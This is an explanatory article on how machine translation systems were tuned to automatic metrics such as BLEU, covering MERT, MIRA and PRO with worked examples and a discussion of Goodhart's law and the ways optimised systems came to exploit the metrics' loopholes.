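# Two decades of tuning machine translation to automatic metrics, and what the record shows

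## How machine translation is built and scored

Machine translation (MT) is the use of a computer program to translate text from one human language into another. Since the early 2000s, most developers have checked whether each new version of their system is better than the last by using an automatic metric, a program that scores the quality of a translation without a human judge. The best known metric, BLEU, dates from 2002. It counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same text. In 2003 researchers also began to set their systems' parameters so that the output would score as high as possible on such metrics. They have done this for more than two decades, on three quite different kinds of system, and people have also judged many of the resulting translations. MT therefore provides an unusually long record of what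 happens to quality when developers optimise a stand-in for it.

### Three generations of systems

Statistical systems dominated research from the 1990s to the mid-2010s, and the most successful kind was phrase-based. Developers start from a parallel corpus, a large collection of texts paired with their human translations. A program extracts a table of short word sequences and their likely translations from the corpus, and estimates the probability of each pairing from how often it occurs. To translate a new sentence, the system splits it into short sequences, looks up candidate translations for each and searches for the combination with the highest total score. This total is a weighted sum of scores from separate models, which cover the phrase pairings, how naturally the result reads in the target language, word order and length. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019), a survey of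 the systems that came next, describes traditional systems as using "a very large number of highly engineered features". Each feature needs a weight, and these weights were the first thing researchers set using BLEU.

Neural machine translation replaced this assembly with a single network. An encoder turns the source sentence $\mathbf{x}$ into numbers, and a decoder writes the translation $\mathbf{y}$ one word or word piece at a time, each choice depending on the source and on the words already written:

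$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\mathbf{x})$$

Early neural systems encoded every source sentence as a vector of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed that bottleneck in 2015 with attention, which lets the decoder weigh different parts of the source at each step. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) traces the development from attention to Google's production system of 2016 and to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which its inventors developed and tested on translation. Ordinary training of a neural system raises the probability of each successive word of the human translation. Because this training uses no metric and the system has no short list of weights to adjust, optimising it for BLEU required a different method.

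The third generation uses large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns to predict text from an enormous collection in many languages, and it picks up translation along the way through what *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), borrowing the phrase from earlier work, describes as "incidental bilingualism" in the data. Developers may then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on translation. LLMs now dominate WMT, the yearly conference on machine translation whose contests rank systems by human judgement. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 submissions used LLMs, usually with fine-tuning, and that Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. A year later, many entrants had built larger systems around the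 models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM writes a series of refined candidates for each passage, and LLMs then compare every pair of candidates to choose one. The conference programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes several multi-agent systems and an entry built from dictionaries and translation rules, a technique older than all three generations.

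### Why developers wanted an automatic score

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) were working on statistical systems at IBM when they introduced the metric in *BLEU*. They objected that a human evaluation could take weeks or months and that nobody could reuse the labour. Developers change their systems daily and need to sort good ideas from bad ones as they go.

The English source texts in the WMT25 test set had about 9,000 words in each of four or five domains, or about 40,000 in total. To have people judge twenty variants of one system in one language pair, a developer would have to pay them to read roughly 800,000 words of translation, and again after the next round of changes.

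Human scores are expensive, and they also vary widely between evaluators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) points out that evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its latest translation models, describes a test in which ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. BLEU gives the same translation the same score every time, in seconds and almost for free. This repeatability doesn't make BLEU accurate, but it was very useful to developers comparing one day's system with the next.

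### How BLEU works

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and the standard version uses runs of one to four words. For each length, it computes precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference.

BLEU clips n-gram counts because plain precision is easy to inflate. If the reference is *the committee postponed the vote until next week because of the strike*, an output of *the* repeated twelve times would score 12/12 on single words, since every one of them occurs in the reference. Clipping counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference or, if there are several references, in the one that contains it most often. *The* occurs three times here, so the clipped precision is 3/12.

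The four clipped precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$ then go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty (BP) multiplies the result:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. The score runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

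The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short output. Without it, the four words *because of the strike* would score a perfect 1, since they match the reference at every length. With $c=4$ and $r=12$ the penalty is $e^{-2}$, and the score falls to 0.14. Papineni (2002), in a conference abstract from the same year, wrote that the penalty "prevents cheating", so the possibility of output that suits the score and not the reader was recognised from the beginning. The abstract also explains why the score combines matches of different lengths. Single-word matches represent adequacy, or whether the content has come across, and longer matches represent fluency.

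Now compare three outputs of twelve words each, so that the penalty plays no part.

- Output A: *the committee postponed the strike until next week because of the vote*
- Output B: *owing to the strike the panel delayed the vote until next week*
- Output C: *owing to the strike the panel delayed the ballot until next week*

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
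| A (wrong meaning) | 12/12 | 10/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 0.70 |
| B (correct paraphrase) | 8/12 | 5/11 | 3/10 | 2/9 | 0.38 |
| C (correct paraphrase) | 7/12 | 3/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0 |

Output A gets the facts backwards but scores highest by a wide margin. Output B is a good translation and scores about half as much. Output C differs from B by one synonym, which removes its last four-word match with the reference. Because the metric takes a geometric mean of the match rates for each phrase length, having no four-word matches reduces C's whole score to zero.

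Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets rather than single sentences. It divides the total number of matches across the test set by the total number of n-grams in the output, and the lengths $c$ and $r$ are totals too. Output C would add no four-word matches and nine misses to totals in the thousands, so the score would hardly move. If sentence scores were averaged instead, each zero would count in full. A second or third reference also helps, since a paraphrase that misses one may match another. Over some hundreds of sentences, the effect of synonyms that fail to match is meant to even out, so that the better system scores higher.

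### The validation of 2002

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories translated into English. They compared three commercial programs with two human translators, one a native speaker of neither language and the other a native speaker of English. Scored against two reference translations, the programs got about 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the humans got 0.19 and 0.26.

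Two groups of ten judges, none of them professional translators, then rated all five translations of 50 sampled source sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The first group were native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency. The second were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings of the five systems was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the bilingual group.

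Those figures are very high, but they rest on only five data points, two of which are human translators. In 2002 human translators were so far ahead of programs that any score that put them well above the machines would have correlated strongly with the ratings. Papineni and colleagues noted that BLEU also separated the two better programs, which the judges had rated close together. That is a harder test, but it involves only one pair. Researchers soon had harder cases to examine, and a well-known 2006 critique described systems that BLEU and human judges ranked differently. Also, nobody had built any of the five systems in the 2002 study to do well on BLEU, which was easy to overlook at the time.

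### Agreement on systems and agreement on sentences

The 2002 correlations measure how well a metric and people agree on which system is better overall, which researchers now call system-level agreement. Segment-level agreement is agreement on which translation of a single passage is better. The three outputs in the table show a metric failing at segment level, but such failures do not necessarily reduce system-level agreement. A metric's mistakes largely cancel out over a test set if they affect all systems equally, but not if they affect one system in particular, such as one that habitually rephrases.

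WMT tests metrics at both levels. In the 2026 contest, for which WMT (2026) set out the rules, entrants predicted a quality score for each passage, and the organisers compared the predictions with human scores passage by passage and over the whole corpus. *Hy-MT3* reprints some of the results, averaged over eight translation directions. They include spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that counts word pieces in place of words:

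| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked official entry (an LLM judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |

The columns use different measures, so figures are comparable only within a column. The system-level figure is a kind of accuracy over pairs of systems, where guessing would give about 0.5, and the segment-level figure is a correlation, where guessing would give about 0. A method from 2002 that takes no account of meaning is still fairly close to the best available method at identifying the better system, but far behind it at identifying the better translation of a given passage. The references in that contest were machine output that people had corrected, or that an automatic procedure had selected and reviewed. Such references are unusual and may have raised or lowered spBLEU's results.

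A metric can also be strong at one level and weak at the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) found that large LLMs did well at system level, but older metrics that compare output with a reference beat them at segment level. Which level matters depends on the job. A developer choosing between two finished systems needs system-level agreement. A procedure that picks the best of several candidate translations of one sentence, or adjusts a model after every sentence, needs segment-level agreement, and BLEU is weakest at that level.

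### A measure and a target

Papineni and colleagues tested a metric as a way to measure finished systems, where developers build a system however they like and look at the score afterwards. Picking and adjusting use the metric as a target instead, with a procedure that searches possible weights, model parameters or candidate outputs for whatever scores highest. Given outputs A and B from the table, such a search would keep the mistranslation because it scores higher.

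The general worry is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Taken literally that is too strong, and a little mathematics helps to see when it holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very basic model,

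$$M = G + \xi$$

in which $M$ is the metric, $G$ the goal (here, the quality of a translation as people would judge it) and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. Whoever selects for high $M$ selects for high $G$ and for high $\xi$ together. Suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed. Then the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score, namely $\sigma_G^2/(\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2)$, where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ are the variances of goal and discrepancy. With equal variances, an output that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. The score overstates the progress, but chasing it still pays. The picture changes if large discrepancies are less rare than a normal distribution allows. Where the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, metric and goal are negatively correlated among the top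 values of the metric. Past a certain point, then, a higher score means a worse result.

The discrepancy between a metric and its goal may also depend on the goal, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the form of this dependence can matter a great deal. BLEU's discrepancy probably does depend on translation quality. A skilled translator who finds a better wording than the reference loses points for it, so BLEU may well underrate the best translations most. The paper also suggests combining several metrics of the same goal, in the hope that their errors partly cancel.

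*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains at length two ways the link can fail, taken from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart is the five-points-for-ten case, in which the correlation is imperfect, so the winner is partly lucky, and one can allow for that by expecting less. *Extremal* Goodhart is harder to foresee. It occurs when optimisation pushes the output outside the range in which anybody observed the correlation. The judges of 2002 rated ordinary translations by programs and people, so their ratings are poor evidence about text that a search procedure picked from thousands of candidates for its BLEU score. Weak optimisation may never leave the observed range, so a metric can pass a cautious trial and then fail under stronger optimisation.

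The other two types summarized in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) are *causal* and *adversarial*. In the adversarial type, somebody games the proxy on purpose. In the causal type, the metric correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, good translations tend to share words with the reference because they are good, so padding a system's output with words likely to be in the reference does not in itself improve the translation.

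As developers optimise machine translation systems for a metric, the link between that metric and human judgement weakens, a problem known as proxy drift. Quality may still rise, but more slowly than the score, or it may stand still or fall. The score rises in all these cases, so telling them apart requires a judgement from outside the optimisation. A metric's good record is not enough, because it comes from systems that were less heavily optimised for that metric. This also applies to the learned metrics (neural networks trained on human ratings) that have replaced BLEU for many purposes. WMT's organisers allowed for this problem when they released a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics in August 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate outputs,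 and that the human evaluation will supersede it.

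## Fitting a translation system to BLEU with minimum error rate training

The earliest statistical systems multiplied two probabilities, one from a translation model and one from a language model, and weighted them equally. As developers added more models, they needed a way to decide how much each should count. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed choosing the weights that gave the best automatic score on a sample of text. The method, known as MERT, dominated the field for years, and the score was usually BLEU.

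### The log-linear model

Let $h_m(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$ be the score, or feature, that component model $m$ gives to a candidate translation $\mathbf{y}$ of a source sentence $\mathbf{x}$. Most features are logarithms of probabilities. With weights $\lambda_m$, the system's total score and the resulting probability are

$$s(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m h_m(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}), \qquad P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{s(\mathbf{y})}}{\sum_{\mathbf{y}'} e^{s(\mathbf{y}')}}$$

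The second formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model is called "log-linear" because the logarithm of the probability is linear in the features, apart from a constant. To translate, the system only needs the first formula, since the candidate with the highest score also has the highest probability. The experiments in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) used a Google system with 20 to 30 features.

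The traditional way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the correct translations in the data as probable as possible. Those weights need not give the best BLEU. If a change of weights raises the probability of a correct translation from 1% to 10%, the likelihood rises tenfold, but the system still outputs a bad candidate if that candidate has a probability of 30%. Doubling every weight changes all the probabilities without changing the output. The likelihood is also the same whether the remaining probability goes to a close paraphrase or to gibberish, whereas BLEU gives partial credit. These differences would matter little if the model described translation perfectly, but it is a weighted sum of two dozen rough scores, so any choice of weights is a compromise, and the best compromise for one criterion is generally not the best for another.

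Optimising BLEU directly is awkward, though, because there is no useful gradient to follow. A slight change to a weight usually leaves the same candidates ranked first, so BLEU doesn't change. When the weight has moved far enough to put a different candidate first for some sentence, BLEU jumps. Och's solution was to compute where all the jumps are.

### A worked example

MERT needs a tuning set, typically one or two thousand sentences with reference translations. The system translates each sentence with initial weights and keeps the $n$ highest-scoring candidates, called an n-best list. Published experiments used values of $n$ from 50 to 1,500.

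This example uses the sentence about the committee and the strike from the previous section, with the same reference and a list of four candidates. The system has only two features, a language-model score and a combined score for phrase pairs and word order. The feature values are invented, but the BLEU scores are real. The first weight is fixed at 1, and the second, $w$, is tuned.

| Candidate | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Model score | BLEU |
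|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *the committee postponed the strike until next week because of the vote* | −12 | −9 | $-12-9w$ | 0.70 |
| B: *owing to the strike the panel delayed the vote until next week* | −15 | −6 | $-15-6w$ | 0.38 |
| C: *owing to the strike the panel delayed the ballot until next week* | −18 | −5 | $-18-5w$ | 0 |
| D: *the committee postponed the vote until next week owing to the strike* | −16 | −8 | $-16-8w$ | 0.67 |

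Each model score is a straight line in $w$. When $w$ is 0, only the language model counts, and A scores highest. As $w$ grows, A's score falls fastest, so B overtakes it at $w=1$, and C overtakes B at $w=3$. The highest line segments at each value of $w$ form the upper envelope. D lies below the envelope everywhere, so no value of $w$ will make the system choose it, even though it is a good translation. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to compute D's BLEU score.

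That shortcut leaves only the candidates on the envelope to score, so each score can take more work to produce. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013), a short technical note on the geometry, mentions 2009 work that found it feasible to have people provide the scores during tuning.

The output doesn't change between two crossing points, so BLEU doesn't either, and three intervals cover every possible value of $w$. To handle a whole tuning set, the algorithm finds the intervals for each sentence and merges them. It stores each candidate's match counts and length so it can compute BLEU from the totals for the whole set.

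Suppose the tuning set has a second sentence, whose outputs and reference are also twelve words long. When $w<2$, the system picks E, a poor candidate that matches the reference in five single words and one two-word sequence. When $w>2$, it picks F, which differs from the reference in one word.

| Value of $w$ | Outputs | Matches of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU on both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
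| below 1 | A, E | 17, 11, 6, 4 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 2 | B, E | 13, 6, 3, 2 | 0.22 |
| 2 to 3 | B, F | 19, 14, 10, 8 | 0.58 |
| above 3 | C, F | 18, 12, 8, 6 | 0.48 |

The best interval runs from 2 to 3, and a common choice is its midpoint, 2.5. With only the first sentence to tune on, the algorithm would have chosen a value below 1, and the system would have reversed the roles of the vote and the strike. The system avoids this mistranslation only because the other sentence happens to require a higher weight.

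The table also shows why small steps would not work. Any procedure that starts at $w = 0.5$, changes $w$ slightly and keeps only improvements would stay at a score of 0.39, because the next interval up has a lower score.

With more than two features, the algorithm repeats this search for each weight in turn. It can also search along a direction in which several weights change together. If the current weights are $\lambda$ and the direction is $d$, then every candidate's score is still a straight line in the step size $\gamma$:

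$$s(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_m \lambda_m h_m + \gamma \sum_m d_m h_m$$

### Translating again with the new weights

The new weights are the best available for the candidates on the lists. But the system can produce far more translations than the lists contain, and some that scored too low to be included may score highest under the new weights. So the system translates the tuning set again with those weights, adds the new candidates to the lists and repeats the search. It stops when a round produces no new candidates and the weights no longer change.

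The first round of tuning can make a system much worse. Macherey and colleagues tuned a Chinese-to-English system using lists of 50 candidates. When the system translated the tuning set again with its newly optimised weights, BLEU fell by more than 27 points (on a scale of 0 to 100). The weights suited the listed candidates but also favoured many very bad translations that had not been on any list. The system did not recover the loss until the fifth round.

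This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation moves outside the range of the data. The problem is easy to correct here because BLEU can score the terrible new candidates at once, and the next round of optimisation takes them into account. The loop can't correct for output that drifts to where BLEU no longer agrees with human judgement, since nobody collects new human ratings at each round.

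Macherey and colleagues prevented most of the first-round collapse by replacing the lists with lattices. A lattice is a network in which each arc carries a phrase and its feature values, and each path from start to finish is a complete translation. Because paths share arcs, a lattice of manageable size can hold very many candidates. The lattices in their experiments were equivalent to lists of more than $2\times10^{27}$ entries.

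The program builds the envelope node by node, because there are too many lines to draw individually. A partial translation's score is also a straight line in $\gamma$. Following an arc adds the same line to the score of every partial translation that passes along it, which leaves their order unchanged. Where arcs meet, the program merges the lines and discards any that lie below the envelope. This is safe because any continuation that raised a discarded line would raise its competitors equally. Macherey and colleagues proved that the final envelope has no more segments than the lattice has arcs, so the computation remains fast.

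With lattices, BLEU fell by less than half a point in the first round, and tuning reached its best result in 5 rounds. Macherey and colleagues ran the n-best version for 25. On unseen test text, the lattice version scored higher than the n-best version by 1.0 BLEU point for Arabic to English, 0.7 for Chinese to English and 2.3 for English to Chinese. On the tuning data, however, only the Arabic system had improved. Two sets of weights that look equally good in tuning can therefore differ by more than two points on new text. Macherey and colleagues attributed the difference to the n-best version's large initial drop, which had moved its weights far from a sensible starting point.

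### Lucky and unlucky runs

MERT finds the best point on any line it searches, but it has a weight to set for every feature. It can stop at a set of weights that changing any single weight would not improve, even though a better combination exists elsewhere. Developers therefore started it from many random points and kept the best result. Macherey and colleagues also searched in hundreds of random directions in each round, which added 0.1 to 0.6 BLEU points on test text.

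Because of this randomness, the same system tuned twice on the same data ends up with different weights. Clark, Dyer and colleagues measured the effect in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (2011) by tuning two Chinese-to-English systems 300 times each. One was an ordinary phrase-based system and the other was hierarchical, meaning its phrases can contain gaps for other phrases. The phrase-based system averaged 48.4 BLEU on the test set and the hierarchical one 49.9, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 from the optimiser alone. The ranges overlapped, so a researcher who tuned each system once could have seen little or no difference, or even the system with the lower average ahead.

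Tuning once was normal practice. Clark and colleagues showed what could follow by picking particular runs and applying a standard significance test:

| Runs compared | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky run of the baseline, unlucky run of the new system | p = 0.25 | p = 0.95 |
| Median run of each | p = 0.15 | p = 0.13 |
| Unlucky run of the baseline, lucky run of the new system | p = 0.0003 | p = 0.003 |

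The German-to-English systems, tuned 50 times each, differed by only 0.2 points on average, but a well-chosen pair of runs could still produce a highly significant result. Papers at the time commonly reported improvements of a fraction of a point, and some must have been due to luck with the optimiser. Clark and colleagues suspected that researchers informally trusted only gains above one point because they were aware of this. They recommended tuning every system at least three times.

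Others tried to reduce the variation. Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2011) averaged the weights from several runs, which worked about as well as combining the translations and took less computation. Macherey and colleagues described merging neighbouring intervals with the same error count, so that the chosen weight falls in a wider and presumably more reliable range. The survey page *Parameter Tuning* lists a related idea from 2008, averaging BLEU over a small window to avoid narrow peaks.

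### From two dozen features to thousands

A more basic limit was the number of features MERT could handle, which was fewer than 30 according to the slides for *11,001 New Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Chiang, Knight and Wang, 2009). In *Tuning as Ranking*, Hopkins and May (2011) demonstrated the problem with artificial data. They invented a set of correct weights, generated 500 "sentences" with 100 random candidates each, and scored the candidates with those weights. MERT then had to recover the weights. This is much easier than real translation, since a perfect answer exists and the data contain no noise. Even so, the recovered weights resembled the correct ones less and less as the number of features rose from 10 towards 1,000. When they gave MERT hundreds or thousands of real features, BLEU stayed near 0 in every round.

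This limited the design of systems as well as their tuning. If developers noticed that a system inserted *the* too often, the obvious remedy was a feature that counted insertions of *the*, but they could add only a few such features.

MIRA, the margin infused relaxed algorithm, was the first widely known way around the limit. It works through the tuning set in small batches and adjusts all the weights after each one. In the version that Chiang and colleagues used, the system produces a large set of candidates for each sentence, and the algorithm picks as a target the one with the highest sum of BLEU and model score. That is a good translation which the system already comes close to choosing. The algorithm also collects three groups of rivals: the candidates with the highest model scores, those that score highest on model and BLEU together, and those that the model scores highly despite poor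 BLEU. It then looks for new weights $\lambda'$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert\lambda'-\lambda\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max_j\left(\ell_{ij} - \Delta h_{ij}\cdot\lambda'\right)$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the amount by which rival $j$ for sentence $i$ falls short of the target in BLEU, and $\Delta h_{ij}\cdot\lambda'$ is the target's lead in model score. This lead should be at least as large as the difference in BLEU, so the target has to beat a bad translation by more than a mediocre one. The first term keeps the new weights near the old ones. With $C$ set to 0.01, each update is small, which prevents a few sentences from pushing thousands of weights to extreme values.

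Chiang and colleagues increased the number of features in a hierarchical system from 11 to 10,990. BLEU rose by 3.0 points on the tuning set and 1.5 on the test set, so about half the gain came from fitting the tuning set, which had only 2,010 sentences. They also increased the number of features in a system based on English syntax from 25 to 283, which raised BLEU by 1.1 points on the test set.

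Some of the improvement was indirect. The syntax-based system often moved phrases like *X said* from the start of a Chinese sentence to the middle or end of the English one. Many different rules caused this error, and no feature addressed it. It disappeared because the faulty translations tended to contain more commas, which MIRA had learned to penalize, even though the commas themselves were not the problem.

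MIRA was complicated to build, and few people adopted it at first. Hopkins and May counted one paper that used it in the 2010 proceedings of the field's main conference, compared with 15 that used MERT. Their alternative, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), keeps MERT's loop of translating and tuning and replaces only the search for weights. They turned that search into the task of putting pairs of candidate translations in the right order, which standard software could already do.

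In the worked example, candidate A has a higher BLEU than candidate B, so it should also have a higher model score. Subtracting B's features from A's gives $(3,-3)$, so the condition is $3\lambda_1 - 3\lambda_2 > 0$. An off-the-shelf classifier takes thousands of such differences and finds weights that satisfy as many of the conditions as it can. It cannot satisfy all of them. For example, D also has a higher BLEU than B, but subtracting B's features from D's gives $(-1,-2)$, and $-\lambda_1 - 2\lambda_2$ is negative whenever both weights are positive.

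For each sentence, PRO samples 5,000 pairs of candidate translations, drops those whose scores differ by less than 0.05 and keeps the 50 with the largest differences. Each round combines one tenth of the new weights with nine tenths of the previous ones, which steadies the process. Across twelve combinations of system, language pair and feature set, PRO did about as well as MIRA or better on test text. A phrase-based Arabic-to-English system tuned with PRO reached a BLEU of 41.9 with 6,333 features, compared with 41.1 with the usual 15. PRO also varied less between runs than MERT. Over five runs of one Urdu-to-English system, the standard deviation was 0.05 points for PRO and 0.13 for MERT. *APRO* (Dreyer and Dong, 2015) later removed the sampling and ranked all pairs, so the same initial weights always lead to the same result.

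### Why PRO's translations came out short

PRO compares pairs of candidates, so it needs a score for each sentence, and plain BLEU would often be 0, as it is for candidate C. PRO instead uses a variant called BLEU+1, which adds one to the number of matches and one to the number of n-grams at every length. This gives candidate C a score of 0.25. Hopkins and May knew this was an approximation, and they measured the finished systems with plain BLEU.

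PRO produced translations that were too short. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) traced this mainly to the BLEU+1 score. Adding one to the counts raises precision, especially for short outputs, but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged, so the balance between the two shifts in favour of leaving words out.

Deleting the first word of candidate C leaves *to the strike the panel delayed the ballot until next week*, which is ungrammatical. Yet BLEU+1 rises from 0.2471 to 0.2474. The gain is tiny, but a slight, consistent preference is enough to influence an optimiser that compares thousands of pairs.

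Nakov and colleagues also pointed to sentence-level scoring's disregard for total length. When BLEU is computed over a whole test set, a translation that is too long can offset one that is too short, but a sentence-level score doesn't allow this. If each sentence scores slightly better when it is a little short than when it is a little long, the output as a whole will be too short.

To separate the effect of the score from that of the optimiser, they ran PRO with MIRA's corpus-level BLEU, which is computed against a running total of counts from other sentences, and MIRA with PRO's sentence-level BLEU+1. The table shows the length of the output on the tuning set as a fraction of the reference length. The first data set is Arabic news and web text, and the others are Arabic translations of talks, with the tuning and test sets swapped in the last column.

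| Optimiser and score | News and web | Talks | Talks, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, sentence-level | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| MIRA, sentence-level | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| PRO, corpus-level | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, corpus-level | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus-level | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

Both optimisers produce output of the right length with the corpus-level score, but output that is too short with the sentence-level score. PRO's output is shorter than MIRA's, so its way of choosing pairs probably also shortens the output.

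The simplest repair is to add one to the reference length as well. The full version of C then correctly scores higher than the mutilated one, 0.2274 to 0.2259. In the experiments, this raised the length ratio on the exchanged talks from 0.952 to 0.991 and test BLEU by 0.65 points, the largest gain of any fix. Another repair lets the penalty turn into a bonus for long output. It added 0.36 points on news and web text but made the output too long on the talks, where BLEU fell by 0.71 in one direction. Nakov and colleagues advised trying several fixes on each dataset and keeping the one whose output length comes closest to that of the references on the tuning set. Users of Moses, a popular open-source translation system, could also run a few rounds of MERT after PRO to correct the length.

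PRO could fail in the opposite direction as well. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) noted that it sometimes produced pathologically long translations.

These gains are all in BLEU, so they are weak evidence that readers were better off. The episode does show that optimising a close approximation of BLEU was enough to lower BLEU itself. The approximation differed only in adding 1 to n-gram counts and in scoring each sentence separately instead of the whole corpus, and these differences caused the drop.

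### Loopholes in BLEU itself

Corpus-level BLEU gets the total length right, but it has a weakness of its own. *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, 2008) describes three cases from ordinary work in which versions of one system obtained scores that were "questionable or even absurd". All three arose because the brevity penalty depends only on total length, so a system that is wordy in one place can leave words out in another without being penalized. Improving one sentence can therefore lower the score of the whole, and making it worse can raise the score.

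One significance test replaces a baseline's sentences one at a time with those of a rival system and checks whether BLEU goes up or down. Of two versions of a system, one scored 29.6 with output slightly longer than the references, and the other scored 29.3 with output slightly shorter. According to the test, each was significantly better than the other. When the baseline is a little too long overall, a shorter sentence can replace a longer one without a length penalty, but replacing all the sentences at once would incur one.

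In the second case, Chiang and colleagues tuned one Arabic-to-English system on newswire, one on weblogs and one on a mixture. The specialised systems scored higher than the mixed one on their own material (51.1 to 47.9 on newswire and 16.8 to 16.3 on weblogs), but the mixed system scored higher on the combined test set (31.5 to 30.4). Its newswire translations were 14% longer than the references and its weblog translations 13% shorter, so it produced extra words on the easier text, where they were likely to match the references, and fewer on the harder text. This was unintended. Weblog references contained more English words per Arabic word than newswire references did, so a system that used the same ratio for both produced translations that were too long for newswire and too short for weblogs.

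In the third and most blatant case, some systems had rules that delete a source word, with a weight that MERT sets. Deletion is sometimes right, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart. With such rules, a Chinese-to-English system deleted 7.7% of the words in the test set, and its BLEU rose from 39.3 to 40.1. Some of the deletions removed essential content. A headline about urban construction becoming a new hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai came out as "become new foreign investment hotspot", omitting urban construction and Qinghai.

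Deleting words might still help on balance if the remaining text reads better. Chiang and colleagues had no human ratings to settle this, so they built a system that could only delete whole sentences, which meant that deletion could not make the rest of a sentence read better. After tuning, the system left out 8.6% of the test set, yet its BLEU score of 39.1 was not significantly lower than the original 39.3.

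Their fix was a stricter brevity penalty, in a version of the metric called BLEU-SBP. In place of the total output length it uses

$$\sum_i \min(c_i, r_i)$$

where $c_i$ and $r_i$ are the lengths of output and reference for sentence $i$. Extra words in one sentence no longer make up for missing words in another. For two references of 12 words each and outputs of 16 and 8 words, ordinary BLEU compares 24 with 24 and applies no penalty. The strict version compares 20 with 24 and multiplies the score by 0.82.

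After tuning with BLEU-SBP, the sentence-deleting system deleted almost nothing, and the specialised systems beat the mixed one on the combined test set as well as on its separate parts. The word-deleting system still dropped 5.0% of the words, but this no longer gave it a significant advantage on the test set. The organisers of CWMT2008, a Chinese evaluation campaign, adopted BLEU-SBP, and Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) reported that the metric solved the problem at sentence level.

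Chiang and colleagues also proposed the 4-gram recognition rate, a metric that can be computed sentence by sentence. It subtracts a penalty for inserted words from the number of matching word sequences, then divides the result by the number of sequences in the reference. On data from a 2007 contest, its average correlation with human judgements was 0.716, compared with 0.719 for BLEU-SBP and 0.671 for BLEU. By adjusting the penalties they found a setting with a correlation of 0.789, but it gave systems an unlimited reward for inserting words that did not belong. They attributed the high correlation to the small number of systems in the contest, none of which had been padding its output, and suggested that future tests of metrics include a few dummy systems with absurdly long or short translations.

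## Tuning the same system to different scores

MERT works with almost any automatic metric, so a researcher can test the effect of changing the metric while keeping the system, tuning text and optimiser fixed. Och did this in the paper that introduced the method, tuning one system to several metrics and scoring each tuned version on all of them. Each version tended to do best on the metric it was tuned to. For example, tuning to BLEU improved the BLEU score but worsened the word error rate.

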